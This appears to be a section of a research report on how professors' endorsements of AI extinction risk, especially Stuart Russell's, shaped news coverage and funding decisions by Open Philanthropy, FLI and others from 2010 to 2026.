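A verified signature on the CAIS statement shows only that the person was willing to say publicly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is enough to give the concern some legitimacy. We cannot tell from their signatures alone whether Diyi Yang, Mehran Sahami and Jean-Claude Latombe at Stanford think the risk is 1% or 50%, or what they want governments to do. A signature on the 2015 letter is almost no evidence of belief in catastrophe.

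An interviewer can learn what a signature leaves unclear by asking the professor directly. It would be useful to name a specific outcome and period, then ask how likely the professor thinks the outcome is and what they would give up to make it less likely. Answers to open questions, such as Struckman and Kupiec's "What makes you nervous about AI?", show what people think of first, which may not be what they consider most dangerous.

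People who co-author a paper commit to its argument, but they can still differ about what matters most. When the *Science* paper came out, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* quoted several co-authors. Song called explosive progress in AI "the biggest opportunity and at the same time the biggest risk" for humanity. Philip Torr of Oxford expected the benefits to outweigh the harms if people were careful, and named control of society by governments and industry as one of his biggest immediate worries. Song's comment is much better evidence of her view than her name on a list.

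A change of research is stronger evidence of belief than a signature, because a professor who moves into alignment gives up years that could have gone to something else. It is still ambiguous, since researchers also follow grants and interesting problems, and someone can study how machines learn human preferences just to build a better self-driving car. Russell is the easiest case because he changed his research, wrote a book about the danger and has explained his reasons many times, so we would know what he believes even if he had never signed a letter.

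## How journalists treated AI risk after professors endorsed it

Most people who heard about Russell's concern learned of it from the news, not from a textbook or a list of signatories. Professors' endorsements could have led newspapers to write more about AI risk, reporters to quote different people, or editors to stop treating the idea as science fiction. Any of these changes could happen without the others. For example, a newspaper could run twice as many stories about killer robots and still not interview a computer scientist.

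### Thirty years of the New York Times

The best long-term record of press coverage of AI is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, collected more than three million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers read each paragraph and marked how optimistic it was and which hopes and concerns it expressed.

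AI's share of the newspaper's articles began to climb steeply in late 2009. By 2016 it was more than four times the 2009 level, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast's summary on HackerNoon. Russell began his public campaign only in 2013, so he cannot have started this rise. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but point out that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel. If that story contributed to the rise, professors drew attention to the danger by meeting to discuss it, even though the panel was sceptical overall.

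Concern about losing control of AI also grew. The share of AI articles that expressed it was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers saw the concern in it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. The increase is probably real, though, because they found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

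These figures are a much weaker measure of whether reporters took the danger seriously. Fast and Horvitz illustrated "loss of control" with two film examples, Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so a joke about the Terminator and a sober interview with Russell could both count toward it. The keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, long before the endorsements. Yet mentions of AI in fiction grew over the thirty years, and "doomsday" became one of the typical keywords in 2010–15.

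Research on more recent coverage has mostly looked at its topics. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines about ChatGPT as evidence that alarmist coverage often follows existential-risk themes. But a headline seldom shows whom the reporter interviewed. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines which negative impacts of AI the news media prioritize, not whose warnings they report.

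None of these studies separates the effect of professors from that of celebrities or better AI systems. To do so, researchers would need to record the sources quoted in each article and find similar warnings from different kinds of people. This is difficult because the events happened close together. Early in 2015, Musk gave FLI $10 million within weeks of its first open letter. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and about two weeks later the press reported the pause letter, which Musk and Russell had both signed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for the surge of interest in generative AI, which then led to more concern about existential risk. That is plausible for 2023, but the first wave of stories appeared before ChatGPT existed.

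### Hawking and Musk in the headlines

In 2009 the New York Times attributed the worry about losing control of AI to "a group of computer scientists". In a 2015 passage that Fast and Horvitz quote, the worriers are people "like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". The best-known worriers were by then a businessman and a physicist, even though more computer scientists had spoken up since 2009.

The Independent had treated the April 2014 article in much the same way, naming Hawking but not Russell in its headline. Ford (2015), in an essay for MIT Technology Review, contrasted AI's optimists with Hawking, who had warned that advanced AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then quoted a tweet by Musk, who worried that humanity might be just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence.

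Reporters who wanted to quote scientists could find them on either side. Gizmodo covered FLI's January 2015 letter under the headline "Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks", which is stronger than anything in the letter. Two months later, Sherman (2015) wrote in Fortune's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* that fear of robots might be at its highest since the B movies of the 1950s. In *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, a February 2016 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Perkowitz (2016) attributed the fear to "eminent scientists and technologists".

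*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, gives a much fuller account. It takes Bostrom seriously but gives readers plenty of reasons to find him odd. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom drinks blended vegetables for lunch, wears an ankle band with contact details for the company that will freeze his body, and got his ideas from a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem". Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they did not want to be mistaken for crackpots.

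Khatchadourian describes the change in 2015 largely in terms of credentials. Other institutes had added a "gloss of respectability" to Bostrom's ideas, and the people speaking now included "credentialled" figures like the astrophysicist Martin Rees as well as former members of a futurist discussion group. Khatchadourian introduces Russell as co-author of AIMA and one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in the field. Russell told him how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As far as Russell knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

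The sceptics also have credentials. Khatchadourian writes that the people who say AI is not a problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", and he quotes Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, who thought it ridiculous to discuss such risks when AI was "eons away". Readers therefore learned, correctly, that experts disagreed. Without Russell, they might have thought that the experts were all unconcerned and that only a philosopher and some billionaires were worried.

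But Khatchadourian does not attribute the field's change of mood to Russell. Between the AAAI panel's meeting in 2009 and FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015, deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) brought rapid advances in vision, speech and translation. Russell said nearly all the contemporaries he had spoken to could point to progress they had not expected. Even without professors' endorsements, a reporter would have had better reasons to write about AI risk in 2015 than in 2009.

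### "Co-author of the standard textbook"

Russell's textbook is an unusually convenient credential for journalists. They can mention it in half a sentence, and readers who have never heard of him can infer that many AI researchers learned the subject from it. It also addresses the obvious suspicion that anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe does not understand how AI works.

A reviewer of *Human Compatible* in The Next Web used Russell's credentials to vouch for him, writing that he "certainly knows what he's talking about" and listing his Berkeley professorship, two honours and his textbook, which more than 1,400 universities used. Kurt Andersen, hosting Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, introduced him as someone who "co-wrote what became the textbook" and had chaired Berkeley's computer science department.

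Russell's textbook could also earn him respect that did not automatically extend to people who had made the case about AI risk before him. The Spectator Australia reviewed another of his books alongside Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, about the Rationalists, the online community that grew up around Less Wrong. The reviewer asked whether the Rationalists were a doomsday movement or even, as one sceptic put it, a "sex cult", then wrote: "Not among the cultists is Stuart Russell, author of a seminal textbook". Yet Russell and the Rationalists share much of the same argument, and he had credited some of it to Yudkowsky in that textbook.

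Russell's better reception was partly due to his book. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* praised his practical approach, whereas Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had raised eyebrows with its passages on embryo selection. A less famous computer scientist who wrote as plainly might have received similar reviews, but probably fewer.

Scott Alexander began his review for Slate Star Codex with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Russell was only 58, but Alexander, who said he was "only half-joking", suggested that Russell's distinction made up for his age, citing his posts at two universities, his work advising the American military's research agency, and his textbook.

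Khatchadourian quotes the same law shortly before introducing Russell. It is badly lopsided as a rule for laypeople, who would have to treat Russell's eminence as a reason to believe him and Feigenbaum's as a reason to doubt him. It also concerns only whether superintelligent AI is possible. Someone could believe Russell about that and still doubt that such a machine would be dangerous.

Reporters were still introducing Russell by his university in February 2026. Mint (2026) called him an "AI pioneer and UC Berkeley professor" when he spoke in New Delhi. Six days later an AFP report, published by The Straits Times as *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*, called him a "leading researcher" and then gave his Berkeley post. Neither report mentions the textbook. Perhaps he no longer needed it, or perhaps warnings about AI had become so common that they needed little introduction.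 By then, company staff were issuing many such warnings themselves.

The Mint report is a good example of a reporter not checking an expert's claims. Russell compared AI with European nuclear plants, which according to Mint must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said engineers at AI companies had told him that the risk from their work was 60% or 70%, so "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". These figures cannot all be right. A 70% risk is 7 million times one in 10 million, and even certain extinction would be only 10 million times the nuclear limit. The comparison is also between a yearly risk and one with no time limit. Russell may have misspoken, or Mint may have misreported the standard he used. His basic point would hold either way, since a factor of 7 million is alarming enough. Mint did balance his warning by quoting another professor, Sarah Erfani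 of the University of Melbourne, who did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

In August 2026 Air Mail's *The View from Here* called Russell a foundational figure of modern AI who had been warning about the technology since the 1990s, and added that "no one much listened". By then he had given the BBC's Reith Lectures and signed letters with tens of thousands of other people, so the remark is fairer if "listened" means that companies changed how they build AI.

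### Whether the tone improved

Open Philanthropy, the largest early foundation funder of work on AI risk, wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* that popular articles seemed to have recently become somewhat more accurate about AI safety concerns and more sympathetic to the people who held them. It was unsure how large the shift was and how much of it came from the research grants that it and Musk had funded through the institute.

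Open Philanthropy's impression is weak evidence, because it did not count articles, had funded some of the work whose effects it was assessing, and let FLI's staff review the page before publication. It was also assessing the effect of a grant programme, not of professors' endorsement. A month earlier, Low (2017), in *Why AI Has A PR Problem*, had reposted a complaint by the computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan that "press reports about killer robots go largely unchallenged". The two impressions could both be right if coverage had improved in serious outlets but not in others.

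Critics still compared AI risk to science fiction after professors had endorsed the concern. In May 2023 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton publicly warned about AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on present problems. They contrasted risks that are "real and here now" with those of a "science fiction future". Before 2014 the comparison often implied that the people worrying were outsiders, a charge that academic credentials help rebut. Mittelstadt and Wachter used it to object to Hinton's priorities, and credentials do much less to rebut that objection.

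### *Nature* and Huw Price

*Nature* made a similar objection in its June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, whose central paragraphs the AI Now Institute has reproduced. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to develop AI, which helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also complained that "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" was dominating the debate while other communities were left out. Amba Kak, the director of AI Now, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were setting limits on who counted as an expert.

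The claim about regulation is odd, because the signatories of the pause letter had asked for new regulators, outside audits and legal liability. The editors also described who was speaking selectively. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan described the CAIS statement's signatories as "more than 100" AI professors along with other academics and executives. The statement could look like a warning from science or from industry, depending on which signatories a writer mentioned first. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the editors had dismissed the concern "pretty summarily, without engagement" (*Nature on AGI risk*, Marginal Revolution, 2023).

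The most developed reply came from the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly. Both had an institutional interest in the subject, Price as a former academic director of CSER at Cambridge and Connelly as its director at the time. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), the first version of their reply, is dated 22 July. In October, *Nature* printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Price then expanded the argument alone.

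Price summarises his argument as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so an editor who is 99.9% sure that the danger is imaginary still has a reason to take an interest. Price compares the editors with the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after engineers had warned them that its seals could fail in the cold. He thought *Nature* could not possibly have assembled the expertise to make the very strong case needed to dismiss a danger to the whole species.

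Anyone can invent an enormous disaster, however unlikely, and demand attention for it, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price replies that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, and that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of those raising the concern. His argument therefore depends on respected people endorsing the concern. If only cranks feared AI, an editor with a low bar for attention would have no way to choose their disaster over anyone else's.

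This probably explains a change between versions. In July 2023 Price and Connelly wrote that the worried scientists "are not fringe figures", but did not name any. The longer version, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), keeps the phrase and adds Russell, his Berkeley post and the Reith Lectures, which Price calls "a long way from the fringes, by anybody's standards". He was answering the Washington Post as well as *Nature*. In an article about how elite universities like Stanford had become fixated on the danger, the Post had described it as derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

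Russell's standing refutes the claim that only fringe figures believe in the danger, but it is not independent evidence that the danger is real. The Reith Lectures add little to that standing, because the BBC presumably chose Russell for the same reputation that Price was invoking. One institution's recognition of Russell gives the next a reason to recognise him, even if neither has examined his argument. Price says he is not taking a side on the danger and accepts that both camps include major figures.

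His principle also does not refute the whole editorial. It shows that editors should not dismiss the danger, but not how much space to give it or whom to invite to discuss it. Price wants a debate that includes both near and distant risks, and the editors could agree while still thinking that the distant ones had been getting too much attention.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

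*Nature*'s editors, like many others, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Jecker (2024), in a medical ethics journal, blamed this on the "headline-grabbing" nature of existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such headlines distract readers from current harms.

The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable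 AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the results. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce so large a difference, after allowing for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made.

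| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
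| Impact if they occur | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven differences, an increase, is statistically clear. The only decrease, in the second experiment, just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the third, which had more participants. The impact ratings may not mean much, because participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks as about equal. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

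These results are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but they do not rule out other kinds of distraction. Participants could rate every harm on the list highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open how such stories affect funding, regulators' attention and the choice of experts. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

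Hoes and Gilardi did not compare warnings from professors with warnings from anyone else, so their study doesn't show whether a Berkeley title makes such a headline more convincing. Announcing the result on social media, Hoes said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected to the phrase but welcomed the finding, reasoning that any bias Hoes had was towards the opposite result.

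## How funders used the endorsement

Unlike a reporter, a funder has to decide whether a professor's warning justifies spending money. Open Philanthropy is the best-documented case because its staff published their reasoning at each stage, including reasoning they later considered mistaken. It grew out of a project GiveWell announced in 2011 and is now called Coefficient Giving.

### GiveWell's doubts, 2010–12

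Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007, first heard about AI risk that year from people who later became part of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. He took the subject seriously well before any professor vouched for it to him. In a June 2010 post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

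Karnofsky gave his reasons when he interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. He agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals could be an existential risk. But he gave his own intuitions little weight because he knew so little about AI research, and he looked instead at the views of people who should know more. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. Many impressive people had some loose connection with the institute, such as speaking at its conference, but he told the staff that "few explicitly endorse your mission".

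The institute's staff gave Karnofsky two names, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. Thiel had given about $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had raised in the past year. Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one. Neither man was an AI researcher. Later that year, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn came closer to what Karnofsky wanted by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

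Karnofsky had also said that patents, publications or commercial products would impress him. The staff were wary of patents and products, because knowledge that helps people build advanced AI could bring the danger sooner. By their own argument, they had a reason to avoid some of the achievements that would have persuaded outsiders. Russell did not have this problem, because he had earned his reputation by advancing AI long before he campaigned about its dangers.

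In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. One of his main objections was that it simply assumed very advanced AI would be an agent, acting on its own. He thought such AI could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but lets the driver decide whether to take it. He also complained again that the institute lacked impressive endorsements.

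He later explained how these two complaints were connected, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had regarded the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise as the most important fact about the institute. He inferred that computer scientists had a strong argument against it that they hadn't bothered to state, and guessed that it was the argument about tools. He gave this account in 2016, but the 2011 interview supports it, so it is probably not just hindsight.

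### The interviews of 2014

Karnofsky could check his inference by asking computer scientists. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss AI risk, but were uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious.

In January 2014 his team began a short investigation and later published notes from interviews with three senior professors. It interviewed Tom Mitchell first, on 19 February. Coefficient Giving's *Tom Mitchell, School of Computer Science, Machine Learning Department, Carnegie Mellon University* (2014) lists the topics as privacy and data sharing, viruses, and the risks from very advanced AI.

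Russell spoke to the team nine days later. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records several reasons he gave for his colleagues' lack of attention to long-term risks. They associated the idea with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some took it as an attack on their field by people who feared technology, and most were busy with nearer problems. None of these reasons is an argument that the danger is unreal, so this counted against Karnofsky's theory of a strong unstated objection. But the explanation came from someone who already took the danger seriously and was an adviser to CSER at Cambridge.

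Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested a retreat of a week or two for about a dozen researchers, followed by a few years of work to publish a framework and some useful results. He thought the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American military's research agency, might then pay for a full research programme, but that neither was likely to provide money sooner.

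Thomas Dietterich, who signed the 2015 letter as AAAI's president, was less sure that AI researchers were the right people to ask. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that the AI community was concerned about risks to society, but compared its members to the developers of jet propulsion, who were not necessarily the best judges of that technology's effects.

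By June 2014 Karnofsky guessed that researchers were neglecting the problem and had no good reason for confidence. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, changed his mind more than anything else. The book got a lot of favourable attention, though he had expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and the critics' arguments did not seem compelling. Karnofsky did not see any AI researcher use the argument about tools that he had made, so he concluded that it was probably not their unstated objection. Reports from FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that his old view had been wrong.

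Russell had made a similar distinction in the February interview. He said that a system that could only judge whether statements are true would be less dangerous than one that makes decisions, since most of the danger would depend on what people did with its answers. He did not offer this as a reason to dismiss the risk, so it was not the rebuttal Karnofsky had been looking for, but it showed that at least one senior researcher thought the distinction mattered.

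It was better to search for experts' objections than to count their endorsements. Karnofsky had predicted that the best-qualified people would have strong counterarguments, but his team looked and did not find any. The weakness of this method is that the team had to judge how strong the counterarguments were without being experts in AI.

### What the 2015 signatures were worth

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out the team's case in August 2015 and described the signatories of FLI's January letter as "highly-credentialed". Staff based this description partly on a conversation with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and one of their scientific advisers, so they were relying in part on one expert to tell them which other experts mattered.

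Funders also relied heavily on Russell. They cited him as someone who shared Bostrom's concern, and they agreed with him that many critics had missed the best version of the argument by attacking stories about conscious, resentful machines. He may have been right about the critics, but his judgement of them was not a second, independent reason to worry.

The letter asked for research on "robust and beneficial" AI and linked to a separate document that included loss of control as one topic among many. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they did not know how many signatories saw themselves as supporting work on loss of control, but argued that the signatures were a reason for concern either way. If the signatories meant to support such work, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which suggested that the people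 best placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so. The staff considered this also a reason to invest in preparing for the danger.

An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts deserves suspicion, but it is not necessarily a fallacy. Suppose a funder who considers only the arguments would put the chance that the danger is real at 20%, or odds of 1:4. She also assumes, as Karnofsky did in 2012, that computer scientists have examined the danger and are silent because they reject it. If informed silence is three times as likely when the danger is not real, her odds fall to 1:12, or about 8%. The table shows what she should believe after the letter appears and she learns what the signatories had actually done. All the numbers are invented.

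| What she learns about the signatories | Ratio applied to 1:4 | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| They examined the danger and meant to support work on it | 3 | 43% |
| They never examined it | 1 | 20% |
| They examined it, rejected it, and signed because they wanted reliable software | 1/3 | 8% |

Open Philanthropy's staff considered only experts who supported the concern and experts who had never looked into it. They were right that discovering either would raise the funder's belief from 8%. But learning that the experts had never looked only removes her earlier reason for doubt. Computer scientists are about as likely to overlook an imaginary danger as a real one, so their inattention cannot raise her belief above the 20% she had reached from the arguments alone.

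The argument leaves out people who had thought about loss of control and dismissed the risk. Open Philanthropy's staff took the lack of public disclaimers as a sign that signatories had not thought about the question, but a sceptic had little reason to publish a disclaimer about such a mild letter. LeCun, for example, signed it and is sceptical of existential risk.

The experts' inattention is a better reason to fund research on the danger than to believe in it. If nobody qualified has studied a possible catastrophe, the first serious study could be unusually valuable, even if it shows that there is little to fear. But experts also ignore countless foolish ideas, so funders need some other reason to take a neglected danger seriously. Open Philanthropy's staff already found the risk plausible and the stakes extremely large, so their case for funding research did not depend on the signatures.

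The funders thought it premature to advocate regulation, and guessed that it would seem less necessary if people saw computer scientists paying more attention to the risks. Eight years later, Russell and tens of thousands of others signed a letter calling for new regulators.

### Musk's $10 million and the 37 projects

FLI used Musk's 2015 donation of $10 million to invite research proposals. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the grants as the first set explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. FLI planned to distribute about $6 million in the first round, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. The number of applications shows that academics were willing to attach their names to the subject, at least in return for funding, but not that they feared a catastrophe.

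Open Philanthropy's staff decided that $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. They also worried that rejection by FLI would demoralise talented applicants, who might give up on AI safety. Musk's donation had to go out in three equal yearly parts of $2 million, so without the extra money FLI would have struggled to spend all of it if it funded any projects lasting only a year or two.

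The 37 winning projects covered many topics. Researchers at Berkeley and Oxford worked on machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, and a MIRI researcher studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others studied autonomous weapons, the economics of AI, and how AI systems can explain their decisions. Stefano Ermon of Stanford led a project on reasoning under uncertainty. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reports that Russell's own award was $342,727, for a project on value alignment.

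Open Philanthropy's April 2017 review is the best evidence of what the money achieved. By then FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed to him promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. He therefore singled out 13 of the 37 projects, but he had not examined the projects in depth and had obvious reasons to hope they would succeed.

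About eight projects were below the funding cut-off until Open Philanthropy offered money. After a year, six seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The review lists greater perceived legitimacy for AI safety research among the programme's likely benefits, but its authors did not know how large this benefit was. They had also grown more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Once respected professors and a $6 million fund make a topic acceptable, researchers can easily relabel existing projects, so a count of "AI safety" papers becomes a poor measure of how many people have changed their work.

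The competition also failed to attract some of the researchers it needed most. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had been withdrawn between rounds. Russell's endorsement could make the subject respectable, but well-funded laboratories may still have had little reason to complete a long application for a $100,000 grant.

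### The Berkeley centre

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with Russell as its leader. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were among the Berkeley researchers who joined him, and Bart Selman was one of four collaborators in computer science at Cornell and Michigan.

Open Philanthropy's staff gave three reasons for wanting such a centre. They expected it to make AI safety easier for researchers to learn about and perhaps choose as a career. They thought it might let people already in the field spend more time on safety and do better work. And they hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. This last reason concerns legitimacy, which a small non-profit outside the universities could not have offered.

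They also thought that supporting Russell in general was likely to be beneficial. He seemed to them more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior, mainstream academic they knew of, and they saw him as an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Their assessment also shows how few candidates there were in 2016 for a funder that wanted a tenured, famous computer scientist who was deeply worried about AI.

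The staff cited their unfinished research on earlier attempts to build academic fields, which suggested that new centres were very common in successful efforts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because failed efforts may also have usually included new centres, and founding one would then do little to predict success.

The grant of about $1.1 million a year could not pay for everything Russell had in mind. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. His existing grants were much smaller, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. Russell was also applying to the NSF for perhaps $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result, because such grants are very competitive and the decision was months away.

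The staff recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would consider its reputation in the field reasonably good. Because both conditions had to be met, the 50% does not imply that they doubted Russell. Two independent conditions with a 71% chance each would have about a 50% chance of both being met. The spending target was probably harder to meet, since the grant would cover only a little over half of $2 million a year, while the reputation condition required only one favourable adviser.

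Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the outcome. It usually scores such forecasts when it considers renewing a grant, and it records the scores in an internal database. It later gave CHAI more money, which suggests that its advisers thought well of the centre but does not show what CHAI was spending in August 2018.

The outcome would help in judging CHAI but not the forecasters, because a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is 0.25 either way. The forecast also did not cover the grant's main purpose of getting more researchers working on AI safety.

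### Government money

Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that the NSF was unlikely to pay for research on AI risk before the field had a technical framework. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy reported that an NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had since contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 letter. Russell had argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. The resulting NSF document concerned "self-monitoring and self-assessing intelligent systems", a phrase that an ordinary engineer would not associate with existential risk.

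This is the most concrete link in the funder's documents between the open letter and a government agency, but it is second-hand, because Open Philanthropy was reporting its "understanding" of why Munoz-Avila had got in touch. Some new wording in a call for proposals is also much less than the full research programme Russell had described in 2014, so his forecast was not clearly wrong. Open Philanthropy's staff still concluded that academics like Russell might have somewhat more influence than expected over what the NSF and DARPA fund. They also suspected that interest in FLI's grants had contributed to DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

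In 2023 the NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme devoted to safety that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Russell's signature eight years earlier probably doesn't explain the programme, since by 2023 the NSF had many other reasons to take an interest, including the arrival of ChatGPT and Open Philanthropy's offer to share the cost. Any influence the signature had was probably through Open Philanthropy, which Russell and the Puerto Rico conference had helped to persuade.

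### Karnofsky's change of mind

In September 2016, a month after the CHAI grant, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, which gave less weight to professors' opinions. He had spent years asking why so few people with relevant expertise were worried. His answer was that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks (Karnofsky, 2016). They involve technical and social questions that do not belong naturally to any branch of computer science. In the longer account, he added that he knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He had once treated MIRI's lack of endorsements as the strongest evidence against the group.

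He drew the general lesson that he should be less ready to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence that an argument is invalid. He could still consistently give weight to endorsements like Russell's, because an endorsement can be much stronger evidence than silence. If 5% of computer scientists would speak up about a real danger and 1% about an imaginary one, a randomly chosen scientist's silence is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, while an endorsement from the same person has a ratio of 5.

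Nobody chose Russell at random. On these figures, we would expect about ten in 1,000 computer scientists to endorse the concern even if the danger were imaginary, so a funder who looks for a worried professor will almost certainly find one. Karnofsky remarked that "at least one mainstream AI researcher" agreed with Bostrom about alignment. Such agreement is weak evidence of danger, but it is better evidence against Karnofsky's earlier theory that the experts all had some decisive objection, because Russell knew the field as well as anyone and had not been persuaded by one.

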